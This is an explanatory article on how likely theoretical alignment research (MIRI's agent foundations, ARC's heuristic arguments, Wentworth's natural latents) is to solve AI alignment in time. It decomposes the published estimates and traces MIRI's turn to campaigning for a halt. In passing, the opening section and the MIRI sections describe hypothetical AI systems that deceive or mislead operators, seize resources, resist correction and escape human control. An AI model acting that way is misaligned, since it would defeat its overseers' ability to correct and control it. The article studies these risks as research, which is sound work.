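# Estimates of the chance that theory solves AI alignment in time

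## What "solving alignment in time" means in these estimates

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, especially those more capable than people, reliably pursue goals that are good for people. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) use the word in roughly this sense in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They observe that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources. A very capable system with the wrong goal would therefore have reason to acquire resources that people need, deceive its operators and resist correction. Many researchers worry most about takeover, in which AI systems permanently escape human control.

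Most alignment research tries to shape the training of today's machine-learning models or to monitor what they do. A smaller group of researchers hopes to build a theory first, then use it to make systems that people have good reason to trust. Over roughly the past decade, proponents, funders and critics have estimated that plan's chance of success, some as percentages and many only in words. These estimates are hard to compare because people often mean different events by "the chance that theory works".

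### Agent foundations and heuristic arguments

Agent foundations research seeks a mathematical account of reasoning, goals and decision-making in agents, as groundwork for aligning them. The main organization doing this research was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded under another name in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. MIRI says it concentrated on foundational mathematics from 2013 to 2018. It has since turned to public communication and policy, and MIRI (2025) describes its governance work as finding ways to halt the development of superintelligence.

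MIRI called the core of the programme "highly reliable agent design" (HRAD), by which it meant complete, principled descriptions of how an AI should reason and decide. Soares and Fallenstein divided it into four topics. The first, realistic world-models, covers how an agent can learn about a physical world that contains the agent itself. Older formal models had placed the agent outside its environment and connected the two by a narrow channel. Decision theory covers idealised procedures for choosing. Logical uncertainty covers how an agent can reason reliably when it lacks the time to deduce everything that follows from what it knows. Vingean reflection covers how an agent can reason reliably about agents more intelligent than itself.

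Soares and Fallenstein use the history of computer chess to explain the purpose of agent foundations. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, since no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution, which was to lay out the tree of all possible moves and work backwards from the endings. Building the full tree is infeasible, but computer chess relies on the concepts of trees and backtracking, and without them it would be hard to say why anyone should trust a chess program's shortcuts. Agent foundations aims to develop equivalent tools for general intelligence. Soares and Fallenstein grant that in many fields the application came before the theory, but they claim that some theory has to come first where mistakes can cost lives.

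Logical induction, a result on logical uncertainty, shows what success in this field can look like. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses the problem that ordinary probability theory has no room for ignorance about mathematics. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is, so a perfect Bayesian reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. This doesn't help someone who has not computed the digit decide how confident to be.

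*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes an easy way to be right eventually, which is to assign every sentence probability 0, list all proofs one after another, and raise a sentence's probability to 1 when its proof turns up. The hard part is assigning sensible probabilities long before the proofs turn up.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents stands for a probability of 50%. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can generate in polynomial time (roughly, without the work exploding as the problem grows) can earn unbounded profits from those prices while risking only a finite amount. If a reasoner priced every claim of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7"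 at 50 cents, a trader could keep selling those shares, pay out on about one in ten, and profit without limit. A logical inductor's prices must therefore settle near 10 cents for large n, provided no efficient method predicts the digits. The same criterion implies many other properties, including logical consistency in the limit and accurate beliefs about the reasoner's own beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues also give a computable algorithm that meets the criterion.

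Its developers acknowledge that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and does not choose what to reason about, and that its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes. They call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". So a theory can succeed as mathematics without showing whether anyone could use it to build a safer system.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, works on the other family of theory. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, mentions ARC's reputation for unusually abstract work. A heuristic argument makes a mathematical claim plausible without proving it, and ARC wants a formal version that explains why a particular neural network behaves as it does. An algorithm could then turn the explanation into a mechanistic estimate, which predicts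 the network's behaviour from its weights and structure instead of from trial runs on sample inputs.

### Four claims behind one number

A person who states "the chance of success" for either family may mean any of these claims, or some combination of them:

- M: researchers complete the theory before the deadline.
- A: the completed theory applies to the AI systems that developers are then building.
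- U: developers use it.
- N: nothing else would have sufficed.

The probability of M depends on what counts as a complete theory, and there are two different answers in agent foundations. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) draws on MIRI researcher Abram Demski's distinction between building agents and predicting them. A theory for building agents has to yield at least one advanced system whose behaviour people can understand and predict, while a theory for predicting agents has to let people understand and predict the behaviour of every advanced system, including black boxes trained by other people.

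A theory for building is easier to finish than a theory for predicting, so M is higher, but it covers only systems that developers design according to it. If the leading companies are training large neural networks by then, either the theory does not apply or the companies must abandon their methods to use it. A theory for predicting would apply to whatever the companies had made, and most of the doubt is about whether anyone can complete it.

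ARC's stated target also includes part of A in M. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) counts the most ambitious goals as achieved only if ARC can find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, the methods carry over to models that learned from real-world data, and the resulting estimates answer questions that sampling cannot. A theory that met those conditions would already fit real networks. The target has also changed over time. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that much of what ARC now considers central is missing from its two previous public overviews, so older outside estimates for "ARC's agenda" may refer to a somewhat different theory.

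Whether developers would use a finished theory depends more on companies than on mathematics, and cost is a large part of their decision. Researchers call the extra expense of making a system aligned an "alignment tax". Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* considers the case in which finding an explanation takes as much time as training the network, a tax of 100%, and regards that as a small expense for avoiding catastrophe. A company that doubts the catastrophe will happen, and has a competitor close behind, may well disagree.

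The closest figure to N in Christiano's essay is his guess of a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. This differs from N because researchers might find another method after the breakdown, or governments might coordinate to stop AI development. In the other direction, existing methods might be good enough in principle, but developers might apply them too carelessly to prevent a takeover.

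The first three claims combine into the probability that the theory solves the problem:

P(solves) = P(M) × P(A|M) × P(U|M,A)

The vertical bar means "given that". P(A|M) is the probability that the theory applies, given that researchers have completed it, and P(U|M,A) is the probability that developers use it, given that it is complete and applies. Multiplying the probabilities shows why a plan that rests on many assumptions is weaker than one that rests on few, as Rice and Manheim remark. Someone who now thinks it unlikely that any theory will fit neural networks could set P(A|M) too low by reusing that figure, because researchers who had finished a theory of networks would presumably have tested it on some.

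To get from there to a reduction in takeover risk, one has to ask in which worlds the theory makes the difference. It prevents a takeover only if it solves the problem and nothing else would have. For simplicity, let N stand for exactly those worlds in which a takeover happens unless the theory prevents it, so that P(N) is the takeover risk without the theory. Then:

reduction in risk = P(N) × P(solves|N)

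If the theory's prospects are the same whether or not other methods fail, P(solves|N) equals P(solves). That assumption is convenient but may be a poor one. Christiano expects that if existing methods are failing, the world will be chaotic and short of human attention, which would make it harder to finish a theory or use one. But developers who had just watched their own methods fail would have more reason to adopt a new one.

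An example with invented numbers shows how much the reported estimates can differ. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that the theory will be finished before the deadline, a 40% chance that it will apply if finished, and a 50% chance that it will be used if it applies. Suppose they also put the risk of takeover without the theory at 20%, and treat the theory's success as independent of whether other methods fail.

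| Claim that the person reports (all numbers invented) | Calculation | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers complete the theory in time | P(M) | 20% |
| The theory solves alignment | 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.50 | 4% |
| The theory prevents a takeover that would otherwise happen | 0.04 × 0.20 | 0.8%, or under 1% |

This person's beliefs are the same in every row. In the last row, takeover risk falls from 20% to 19.2%. The person could also describe that as removing 4% of the risk, which is easy to confuse with the middle row but is a different quantity. The first row is also easy to misread, because the probability that the theory solves alignment, given that researchers complete it, is 0.40 × 0.50, which is also 20%. Two people could both answer "20%" when one means the probability of finishing the theory and the other means the probability that a finished theory would work.

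Two real estimates of 10% refer to different outcomes. Daniel Dewey, as head of technical AI safety work at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave a 10% chance that a mature HRAD theory would significantly help if it existed. Christiano's 10% is the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in the first place.

### The deadline

"In time" usually means before transformative AI, which is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Christiano's estimate instead uses a deadline of broadly superhuman AI, which is better than people at nearly all work, including research, and would leave ARC's researchers with nothing to add.

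The gap between transformative AI and broadly superhuman AI could be long enough to matter. Christiano writes that the guess he published in 2016 about what transformative AI would look like now reads as a good description of 2026. If theorists must solve alignment before transformative AI arrives, their time may therefore be nearly up, but if the deadline is broadly superhuman AI, results from the years in between still count. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* treats a similar interval, between AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and superhuman AI, as something to estimate separately. An estimate of theory's chances is incomplete unless it specifies which event sets the deadline.

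The question was less urgent in 2014, when smarter-than-human AI seemed likely to be decades away. Soares and Fallenstein, writing that year, expected solutions to the problems they described to help whether such AI came in ten years or in a hundred. MIRI now measures progress against the time when the leading companies succeed in building it. MIRI is also campaigning for a halt, which would raise P(M) by postponing the deadline, even if the research went no faster.

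The deadline also affects whether companies can use the theory. A theory finished a month before the critical system goes into training satisfies M, but a month may be too short for a company to rebuild its methods around new mathematics. An estimator who wants to count only theories finished early enough to be used has to set an earlier deadline for M or lower P(U|M,A).

### Partial usefulness

Much of the case for theoretical work does not depend on it solving alignment. Rice and Manheim sort the arguments for HRAD into four cases, the most modest of which is "incidental utility", the claim that the research improves understanding of some topics that matter for safety. Their example is Wei Dai's view that decision theory helps people see how an AI with a flawed decision procedure might fail. Someone who accepts only the incidental utility case can be nearly certain that HRAD is useful and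 still put P(solves) close to zero.

The other three cases rest on a stronger claim, that aligning smarter-than-human systems is impossible without HRAD. "Deconfusion" is the argument that people must become less confused about agency before they can align advanced systems, whether or not a precise theory results. "Precise specification" is the argument that they need the theory for building agents, and "prediction" is the argument that they need the theory for predicting them. Anyone who accepts one of these arguments must set N very high for any world in which companies build smarter-than-human systems. Two people who agree entirely about the mathematics can therefore still disagree about N.

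The same distinction applies to ARC's work. Christiano counts "smaller paths to impact" separately from the ambitious goals. *ARC's research agenda*, by a mathematician moving into AI safety, discusses whether the programme contains tractable mathematics separately from whether its success would matter.

A theory might prevent takeover without solving alignment. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, distinguishes solving the problem from avoiding it or handling it in some other way. In his earlier notes of the same title, solving the problem requires, among other things, that people have avoided a bad form of takeover, have built the dangerous kind of superintelligent agent, and can get a significant part of the benefits from such agents. By that standard, a permanent halt to AI development would avoid the problem without solving it. Similarly, a theory that could reveal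 that a system was misaligned, but not correct it, might persuade a company to switch the system off. That would reduce takeover risk without adding to P(solves).

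## MIRI's view that the theory is needed but will not arrive in time

MIRI's leaders believe that anyone who builds smarter-than-human AI without understanding how it reasons will very probably lose control of it. They also believe that nobody will gain that understanding before the leading companies build such AI. Of the four claims above, they rate N high and M low. They have argued for a high N in much the same way since 2014. They used to see M as a long shot worth funding, but they no longer plan around it.

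### Why designers would need the theory

Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, summarised MIRI's case after many conversations with its staff. He and his colleagues at Open Philanthropy spent more than 100 hours trying to write more detailed versions and fell back on a simple one. In that version, advanced AI will have an enormous effect on the world, and past some level of capability people will be unable to intervene in many such systems. Designers who have no satisfying description of how an AI should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment. Designers should therefore understand reasoning before they build a powerful reasoner.

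Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director at the time, replied that this was a decent summary but reworded the claim about minor mistakes. He was worried about early design choices that look small but leave the finished system extremely hard to align. He compared them to a decision made in the early 1970s about the C programming language, which marks the end of a piece of text with a zero byte instead of storing the text's length at the start. A program copying the text doesn't know in advance how much room it needs, and if it runs out, it may overwrite neighbouring memory. Attackers still exploit that weakness, and too much software now depends on the convention for anyone to change it.

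Soares also did not think a serious flaw would usually mean disaster. He expected any large piece of software to have trivial flaws, and he did not think AI code had to be free of bugs or proven safe before anyone ran it. He thought a system with a seriously flawed design would most likely not work. Another likely result was that it would be so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to deploy it. He thought a careful project would probably fail either because the team could not build general AI at all, or because it saw clearly that its system was misaligned but could not fix it in a reasonable amount of time.

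With that correction, the case for HRAD is easier to believe, but it depends more on how much time is available. A careful team that gets stuck can leave its system switched off, so a catastrophe would require somebody to lose patience or a less careful competitor to go ahead. Soares wanted the theory early because he expected that, late in a project, developers would find it very hard to improvise a way to keep a system's reasoning directed at the right problems.

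In the discussion with Dewey, MIRI's side listed several failures it considered predictable. A system might push towards extreme solutions, for example, or have reason to mislead its programmers. Its goal might also match the intended one while the system was weak, then diverge from it as the system grew more capable. MIRI expected progress on the basic mathematical problems to help with all of these failures at once, and did not match each problem to a particular failure. It worked on logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about the world will face it, and developers need to understand how the system handles it.

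Soares pointed to Bayesian probability, which researchers use to justify methods in machine learning, as evidence that a basic theory of AI is possible. It is a fair precedent for a theory being useful, but weaker support for a high N, because it doesn't show that engineers would have failed without the theory.

### Modest hopes before 2017

When MIRI began to concentrate on mathematics, Yudkowsky argued that it had a "medium" probability of success. In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong from 2013 or 2014, a reader asked where the estimate came from. Yudkowsky answered that almost nobody else was doing the work. He defined success as building a "Friendly AI", his term at the time for an aligned AI.

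Another participant objected that this was a reason to expect progress, not success. The participant argued that MIRI was racing people working on the easier problem of building AI of any kind, and that getting 80% of the way would be worth nothing if those people finished first. Yudkowsky replied that people sometimes do the impossible, and that he didn't know how to estimate the probability of that. So "medium" was mostly a judgement about how neglected the problem was, and he had not forecast when anyone would complete the mathematics.

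Carl Shulman, a researcher with ties to MIRI, thought the organization worth funding but called "medium" a big overestimate of its chance of making the difference. He argued that if 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety in less than 50 years, then 100 to 500 AI systems not much smarter than people, running 1,200 times faster, should manage it in under a month, since fifty years of work at that speed takes about 15 days. If the mathematics is that easy, the world depends less on people finishing it first. A high M therefore makes a high N harder to defend, provided developers can keep such systems under control while they work.

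Soares gave probabilities for two different events. In 2014 the *Financial Times* reported that he saw only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. According to a MIRI colleague's later account, which Soares approved, his probability of a good outcome for humanity rose to double digits after a conference in Puerto Rico, where some important people impressed him with their understanding and cooperative spirit. It fell again when the political situation worsened and when he decided that those people had understood less than he thought. These changes came from his changing view of people and had little to do with results in agent foundations.

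In 2016 Soares explained that by "medium" Yudkowsky had meant probabilities like 1% or 10%, rather than ones small enough to ignore in practice. Soares did not think MIRI's odds of ensuring that the first general AI designs would be easy to align were "stellar," but he was comfortable saying that they were higher than 1%. This lower bound is the closest MIRI's leadership came to giving a figure for its own success.

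Soares had some reason for encouragement. A year or so earlier he had named five large open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. Garrabrant then developed logical induction, which Soares counted as serious progress on two of the five, perhaps three. But in *All of So8res's Comments + Replies* he conceded that Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI's work was "quite critical".

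### The research that "largely failed"

In 2017 MIRI started a programme that involved more engineering, and its leaders soon put their main hopes in it. Soares said he was most excited by the attempt to find practical foundations for alignable AI that avoided gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by adjusting their weights in many small steps. MIRI kept nearly all of this work private.

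By December 2019 MIRI was reporting "steady progress" but disappointment with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced a search for new approaches with "better odds" of solving alignment, without estimating the previous odds.

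Soares used "largely failed" to describe the programme begun in 2017, though people sometimes misread it as MIRI's verdict on agent foundations. The agent foundations team carried on, and MIRI named two theoretical projects as its most interesting public work of 2020. One was Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, in which the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how one divides up the situation. The other was infra-Bayesianism, a framework by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel for reasoners whose hypotheses may all be wrong.

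Soares said slow progress was part of the reason for stopping. He judged it slow given how far off he thought general AI was and how hard he expected alignment to be. He wrote that the field was "working under a deadline", so sufficiently slow work was worth abandoning even if it might eventually succeed. He didn't know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He and many others at MIRI still had some hope for the theory.

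### From research to a campaign for a halt

MIRI's public statements became much more pessimistic over the next two years. In late 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". In an essay published on April Fools' Day 2022, he wrote that doubling humanity's chances of survival "will only take them from 0% to 0%". He was rounding, since elsewhere in the essay he distinguished a scheme with a 0.1% chance from one with none. A colleague explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that only the title and one answer were jokes.

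Yudkowsky's zero was his estimate of the chance of survival by any route, not just through mathematics. Part of his reasoning was that research on the inner workings of neural networks would produce, at best, a speculative warning that a system might be planning to deceive its operators. He expected company managers to carry on anyway, because the warning would be uncertain and competitors would be close behind. On that view, companies might not use a theory even if it were finished.

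Some of his colleagues were less pessimistic. In a survey from about 2021, five MIRI researchers put the chance of failure at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. The sample is small and self-selected, so it may not represent the staff.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It thought the alignment field was "very unlikely" to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI also called its own policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", but said that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work.

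MIRI gave several reasons for the change. Its researchers judged that current understanding of how to align smarter-than-human systems fell vastly short of what the task would probably require, and that most of the field was avoiding the core difficulties. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of them more than they expected, which made it more plausible that companies could build dangerous AI with few or no new ideas. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate of the time until general AI was nine years, and the mean was 14.6 years. Technical work also lost priority because the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected, which made an alternative to that work more promising.

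MIRI kept its agent foundations team at the same size in 2021 and 2022. In June 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had grown "increasingly pessimistic" about significant results "within the relevant timeframes", and MIRI gave the rapid progress of AI as the reason. Its leaders had also considered redirecting the team's research or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding. Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team.

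By December, MIRI (2024) had concluded that alignment research, including its own, "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". It now thought an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely" unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research. MIRI's whole strategy is to try to bring about that suspension.

MIRI did not regard its earlier mathematical work as a mistake. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, Duncan Sabien, an employee giving his personal opinion, called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk at the time" because its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. He said that a large research push, which he dated to 2020 and 2021, had produced "(essentially) nothing", though he still considered it the right bet.

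### How much the rise of deep learning mattered

Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was becoming the dominant way to build AI while MIRI worked on its theory. Critics complain that MIRI once expected other kinds of AI, then turned to neural networks without changing its conclusions. Sabien answered that the choice between deep learning and older, hand-written AI "was never a crux" for Yudkowsky. As Sabien understands it, Yudkowsky thought alignment would be hard even if builders understood every part of the machine. Neural networks are harder still to align, because developers create them by training and don't know what the parts do.

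Sabien's answer works as a defence of MIRI's belief in the danger, but less well for the odds of the theory. MIRI's 2017 programme was explicitly a search for an alternative to gradient descent, so the leading companies' commitment to large networks lowers both P(A|M) and P(U|M,A), even if one's estimate of the danger stays the same. In explaining why its hopes fell, MIRI has put more weight on slow research and short timelines, so it is hard to say how much deep learning contributed.

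### Yudkowsky and Benson-Tilsen on longer timescales

Yudkowsky doubts that a long halt to AI development would by itself restore much of the theory's chance of success. In a comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Wei Dai reposted a statement in which Yudkowsky said he no longer believed that present civilization would reach alignment "with 30-50 years of hard work". He thought people would first have to increase human intelligence, because today's institutions cannot tell whether alignment work is real or bogus. Soares likewise thinks that people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of ability, but should pursue cognitive enhancement and leave the problem to smarter successors. Under both proposals, the time gained from a halt would go to cognitive enhancement rather than ordinary research.

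Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher and one of the developers of logical induction, is also pessimistic about the next few decades. He compares solving alignment to reaching the moon starting from the technology of ancient Greece. In this analogy, most agent foundations research resembles the work of mathematicians following their curiosity, which is healthy and over a very long time leads to the calculus that rocket builders will need. He thinks some unknown idea might solve alignment within 50 years, but he knows of nobody who has it. Researchers have hardly begun to address basic questions such as what values are, he says.

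Benson-Tilsen did not attach a probability to any date, and his 50 years should not be read as a forecast. He thinks the next person or dollar would do more good making the dangers of AI clear to other people than doing alignment research, because this helps to slow the development of more capable AI. He considers slowing development likelier to work than alignment research, and likelier to help sooner.

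### From "we failed" to "nobody will succeed in time"

MIRI's own failure is a weak argument that everyone else will fail. Soares offered three explanations for it in 2020, and only the difficulty of the subject would apply equally to other researchers. If MIRI had executed its plan badly or started from a flawed theory, a different group could still do better.

How much the failure should change anyone's mind depends on how likely the project was to succeed. Suppose (with invented numbers) that someone gives a 50% chance that researchers can solve alignment in time. If the problem is solvable in time, a project like MIRI's had a 10% chance of working, and if it isn't, the project had none. Learning that the project failed should then lower the 50% only to about 47%. If the project had instead had a 50% chance of working in the solvable case, its failure should lower the estimate to 33%.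 Sabien described the push he had in mind as a speculative idea with a shot at being amazing, which sounds closer to 10%. MIRI's leaders saw from the inside how their work went wrong, and that may have taught them more than the failure alone. But they kept most of the work private, so outsiders have little way to check.

MIRI's leaders never relied on this inference alone. They were already pessimistic about most other people's proposals in 2020, and MIRI noted then that losing faith in its own programme had not made the alternatives look any better. MIRI bases its claim that nobody will succeed on a direct judgement of those alternatives, combined with a deadline.

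Readers of the January 2024 announcement challenged that judgement. One commenter thought that researchers might solve alignment, or at least become much less confused about it, within ten years. The commenter counted only 10 to 20 people who had developed original approaches, many of whom shared the same basic assumptions. A shared assumption also misled physicists in the late nineteenth century, who spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they thought light travelled through, because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest. Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but never took the last step, which Einstein took quite suddenly.

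The Einstein example shows that a field can look stuck shortly before a breakthrough, but not how often that happens, because people forget the problems that stayed hard. I think the small number of attempts is the stronger point. MIRI's accounts support it, showing that MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year on all its work from 2019 to 2023.

Wei Dai raised a different objection, based on MIRI's record. In 2011 he thought the organization was overconfident that it could quickly solve both AI and alignment, and in 2024 he thought it was probably overconfident again, this time about how hard alignment is. He put the chance of doom from alignment failure at about 50%, counting the loss of most of the future's value as doom, and considered that more than enough to justify a pause. Someone can therefore support MIRI's policy without sharing its estimate of the odds, though a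 MIRI representative in the same discussion said he would be much less keen on government intervention if he expected a solution in time.

MIRI's pessimism may also be partly self-fulfilling. Another commenter complained that the organization had demoralized young researchers who might have worked on the problem. Demski spent much of the first half of 2024 on the discussions that ended his team, then looked for grants and jobs. These are real losses to M, but they would have been a poor reason for MIRI to hide its opinion, and they matter little if that opinion is right.

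The deadline is the stronger part of MIRI's argument because it applies to every theory, no matter who is working on it. Even the hopeful reader's estimate of ten years is slightly longer than the nine-year median that MIRI's researchers gave in 2023, and companies would still need time to apply the result. Yudkowsky's further claim, that 30 to 50 years would not be enough, is harder to support. Other people can check a proof, which gives mathematics some protection against bogus work. But they cannot check in the same way whether the proof's definitions describe a real AI system, and a mistake there could go unnoticed for a long time.

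## Researchers who still give agent foundations substantial odds

In 2021, while MIRI's leaders were losing hope, John Wentworth gave his own plan for agent foundations "better than a 50/50 chance of working in time". Wentworth works outside MIRI, now mostly with one collaborator, David Lorell. He explained his reasoning in *The Plan* (2021) and has published an update around the end of each year since. By the end of 2024 he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%.

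Vanessa Kosoy, who runs a separate research programme with some support from MIRI, is also more hopeful than MIRI's leaders. She has mostly expressed her confidence in words rather than numbers.

### Natural latents

Wentworth studies natural abstractions, which are concepts that many different kinds of minds would arrive at because of how the world is. In one of his examples, gas molecules in a box collide chaotically, and each collision multiplies any uncertainty about their speeds. After a short time, the only facts that still help predict the gas are its total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. Wentworth's 2025 update to *The Plan* points out that this is true for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, so all of them have reason to use the concept of energy.

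Natural latents are Wentworth and Lorell's mathematical version of this idea. Take two parts of a system, X₁ and X₂. A variable Λ is a natural latent of the two parts if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once an observer knows Λ, learning X₁ reveals nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: an observer can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

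Suppose someone tosses a bent coin 2,000 times and splits the results into two batches of 1,000. The coin's bias is very nearly a natural latent of the batches, because either batch is enough to estimate the bias closely, and anyone who knows the bias learns nothing about one batch from seeing the other.

The two conditions matter because together they ensure that minds with the same predictions share a concept. Suppose two minds make the same predictions about the tosses, but one summarises the tosses with a variable Λ that satisfies mediation and the other with a variable Γ that satisfies redundancy. Either batch is enough to work out Γ. Since the batches are independent given Λ, they can always give the same value of Γ only if Λ determines Γ. If both variables satisfy both conditions, Γ also determines Λ, so the two minds have the same concept.

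Real systems meet the conditions only approximately. Wentworth's earlier mathematics handled approximation badly, and he considers natural latents to have basically solved that problem.

### From the theorem to an aligned system

Wentworth's 2023 version of *The Plan* describes how such mathematics could lead to an aligned AI. He hopes for a "grand theorem" that links structures inside a trained system to natural abstractions in its surroundings. Researchers could use it to find out which parts of a neural network represent which things in the world. They would then look among the network's own concepts for a good goal and edit the network so that its planning serves that goal, a step Wentworth calls "Retarget the Search".

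The edit requires an AI that plans with a general procedure whose goal researchers can replace. Wentworth treats this as an assumption. Even if it is false, he expects the theorem to remove the main obstacle to understanding what networks represent.

Readers of the 2025 update argued about whether anyone could make such an edit. One noted that people can easily make plans for goals they don't hold, which suggests that planning ability is separable from goals. Another accepted this for a ten-minute task, but asked what it would take to make someone alone on an island spend much of 50 years on one problem in number theory. That person would eventually wonder why they were doing it, and an edit that stopped them from asking such questions might also stop them from thinking well enough to solve the problem. I find the island example more relevant, because an aligned AI would have to keep its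 goal as it continued to learn.

Much of the mathematics is also missing. Natural latents help identify what information a good high-level description must contain, but they are much less help in working out how a mind will represent it. They can suggest which variables belong in a law of physics, but not the law itself. Wentworth and Lorell understand even less about how training puts the structure of the world into a network, and they call that area wide open.

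### How Wentworth got above 50%

Wentworth's 2021 figure covers more than completing a theory. His plan was to clear up the basic confusions about agency, then build an AI that correctly learns human values and pursues them, all before general AI kills everyone. His "working in time" therefore includes M and A, and probably some of U. He jokingly wrote the step after building the AI as an ellipsis, so it is hard to tell how much he had thought about whether companies would use his results.

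His median estimate of the time until general AI was 10–15 years, which he called a gut estimate. The plan fitted into that period because he expected a "phase transition" in alignment research within about five years, when researchers would go from not knowing which questions to ask or which tools to use to having a general roadmap. He based the five years on "eyeballing the current rate of progress" and a gut feeling about how close the right concepts were.

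Wentworth thought a way of measuring abstractions could bring about the transition, much as the thermometer helped the study of heat. Researchers could then test whether a network has a concept of a tree, or of human values. He thought another possibility was theorems about what evolution and training tend to produce, such as theorems explaining why both so often produce modular systems. He did not expect others to find either route plausible yet, and said his odds also included many routes he had not described.

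Having many possible routes to a solution can justify a high probability of success, but only if the routes can fail separately. Wentworth works on abstraction because he thinks nearly every plan gets stuck on it. If he is right, failing to understand abstraction would block most of his routes at once.

Wentworth also expected to make faster progress than MIRI. He argued that MIRI had asked how to design an AI with certain desirable properties, when it should have tried to understand agents in general, including bacteria, cats and markets. For instance, MIRI had studied agents that build copies of themselves by asking what one formal proof system could prove about its successor. Wentworth saw the same problem as a starting point for a model of evolution, which researchers could compare with real organisms. He expected the more general theory to be easier to find because there is so much data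 to check it against. This is a good reason to expect faster progress than MIRI's, but it doesn't show that the progress would be fast enough.

In the discussion of *The Plan 2022 Update* (2022), Wentworth gave a 20–30% chance that general AI would arrive in about five years. The Bayesian Conspiracy's podcast episode *The Plan (to align AI), with John Wentworth* (2023) still gave his odds as better than even. If the plan fails whenever AI arrives that soon, it must succeed in about 63–71% of the remaining cases to reach 50% overall.

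Wentworth thought the work would still be useful if the deadline came early. If he learned that little time remained, he would stop trying to complete the theory and build the best system he could from what people understood by then. He allowed 18–24 months for this, though he expected it to take less than a year. This fallback relaxes the 63–71% requirement somewhat, but it depends on an unfinished theory being good enough.

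### What the updates changed

In 2022 Wentworth reported that theory had progressed considerably faster than he expected and practical application slightly slower. He warned that this pattern can mean a theory is losing contact with reality. He had hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding natural abstractions by mid-2022. His attempt in the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, basically did not work, but a more limited version worked quite well in a small network that generated images of handwritten digits.

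He also stopped insisting on human values as the AI's goal. By then he thought researchers would have to find out by experiment which goals an AI's internal concepts could express, and choose among those. Accepting more goals should make the plan easier to complete, but it also means that his January 2023 estimate of "better than even" was for a somewhat different plan from the one he had described in 2021.

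Wentworth lowered his estimate in the 2024 update to *The Plan*. Much of his earlier optimism had come from the hope that the whole field would soon go through the transition he had predicted, and he had "largely given up on that hope". He had no firm number for the chance of a good outcome, but it was "definitely below 50% now".

His earlier estimate was of the chance that his plan would work, but a good outcome could also happen without it. For example, he gave roughly a 10% chance that ordinary training on human feedback would be enough. But if the plan's success would count as a good outcome, its chance of working must also be below 50%. He didn't write enough to show how far below, so his statement doesn't support a specific figure such as 45%.

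Losing the rest of the field lowers U as well as M. In 2022 Wentworth thought there was a strong chance that AI companies would follow the field if it converged on reading networks' internal concepts and expressing goals in them, though he refused to rely on the companies becoming wiser or better organized. Without that convergence, he and Lorell have to do more of the research themselves and have less reason to expect companies to adopt it.

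Wentworth and Lorell estimated in 2024 that they would have to become about three to four times as productive to feel roughly on track. Taken literally, this estimate means they had 30 to 40 years of work left at their current pace and about ten years to do it. Wentworth considered such an improvement very plausible because he thought working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive. He also said the two had achieved far more than he would have expected in 2020.

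That year they spent three to four months trying to apply the theory by building an image editor that would let users change natural latents inside an image-generating network, for example to move one person's head. The editor did not work very well, and they learned so little from it that they called the project a "pretty major mistake". They had also spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics, without notable results.

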